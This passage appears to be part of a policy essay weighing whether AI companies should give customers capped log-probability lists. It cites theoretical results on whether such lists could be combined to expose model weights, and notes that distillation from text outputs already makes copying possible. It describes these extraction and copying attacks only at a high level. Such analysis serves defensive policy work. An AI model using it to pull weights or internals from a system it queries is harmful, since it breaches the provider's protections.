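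The theory doesn't rule out such an attack. Nie and colleagues prove that capped lists for different prompts don't help to complete one another if the attacker chooses all the prompts in advance and nothing connects the model's probabilities across prompts. They leave open the case of a real model, where the same weights produce all the probabilities and attackers can choose each prompt after seeing earlier answers.

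The opposing argument is that a model's text outputs already let others copy its abilities, which are its most valuable part. In the maths experiment, log-probabilities added little once the written solutions were available, and withholding them deprives customers and auditors of a useful tool. A company that withholds log-probabilities to prevent copying, while selling millions of answers, is misdirecting its effort.

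These results give no good reason to withhold a capped list from customers who already receive the text if the concern is copying, though they come from one very small model.

The case for caution about the weights is stronger because it concerns attacks that nobody has found yet. Known attacks on capped lists have revealed a number format but no weights, and a list that customers cannot adjust gives them little to combine with other features. Each new setting would require the company to reconsider whether the lists could expose the weights. If someone does find an attack, limiting the lists to verified organisations at least lets the company stop sending them and know who received the earlier ones.
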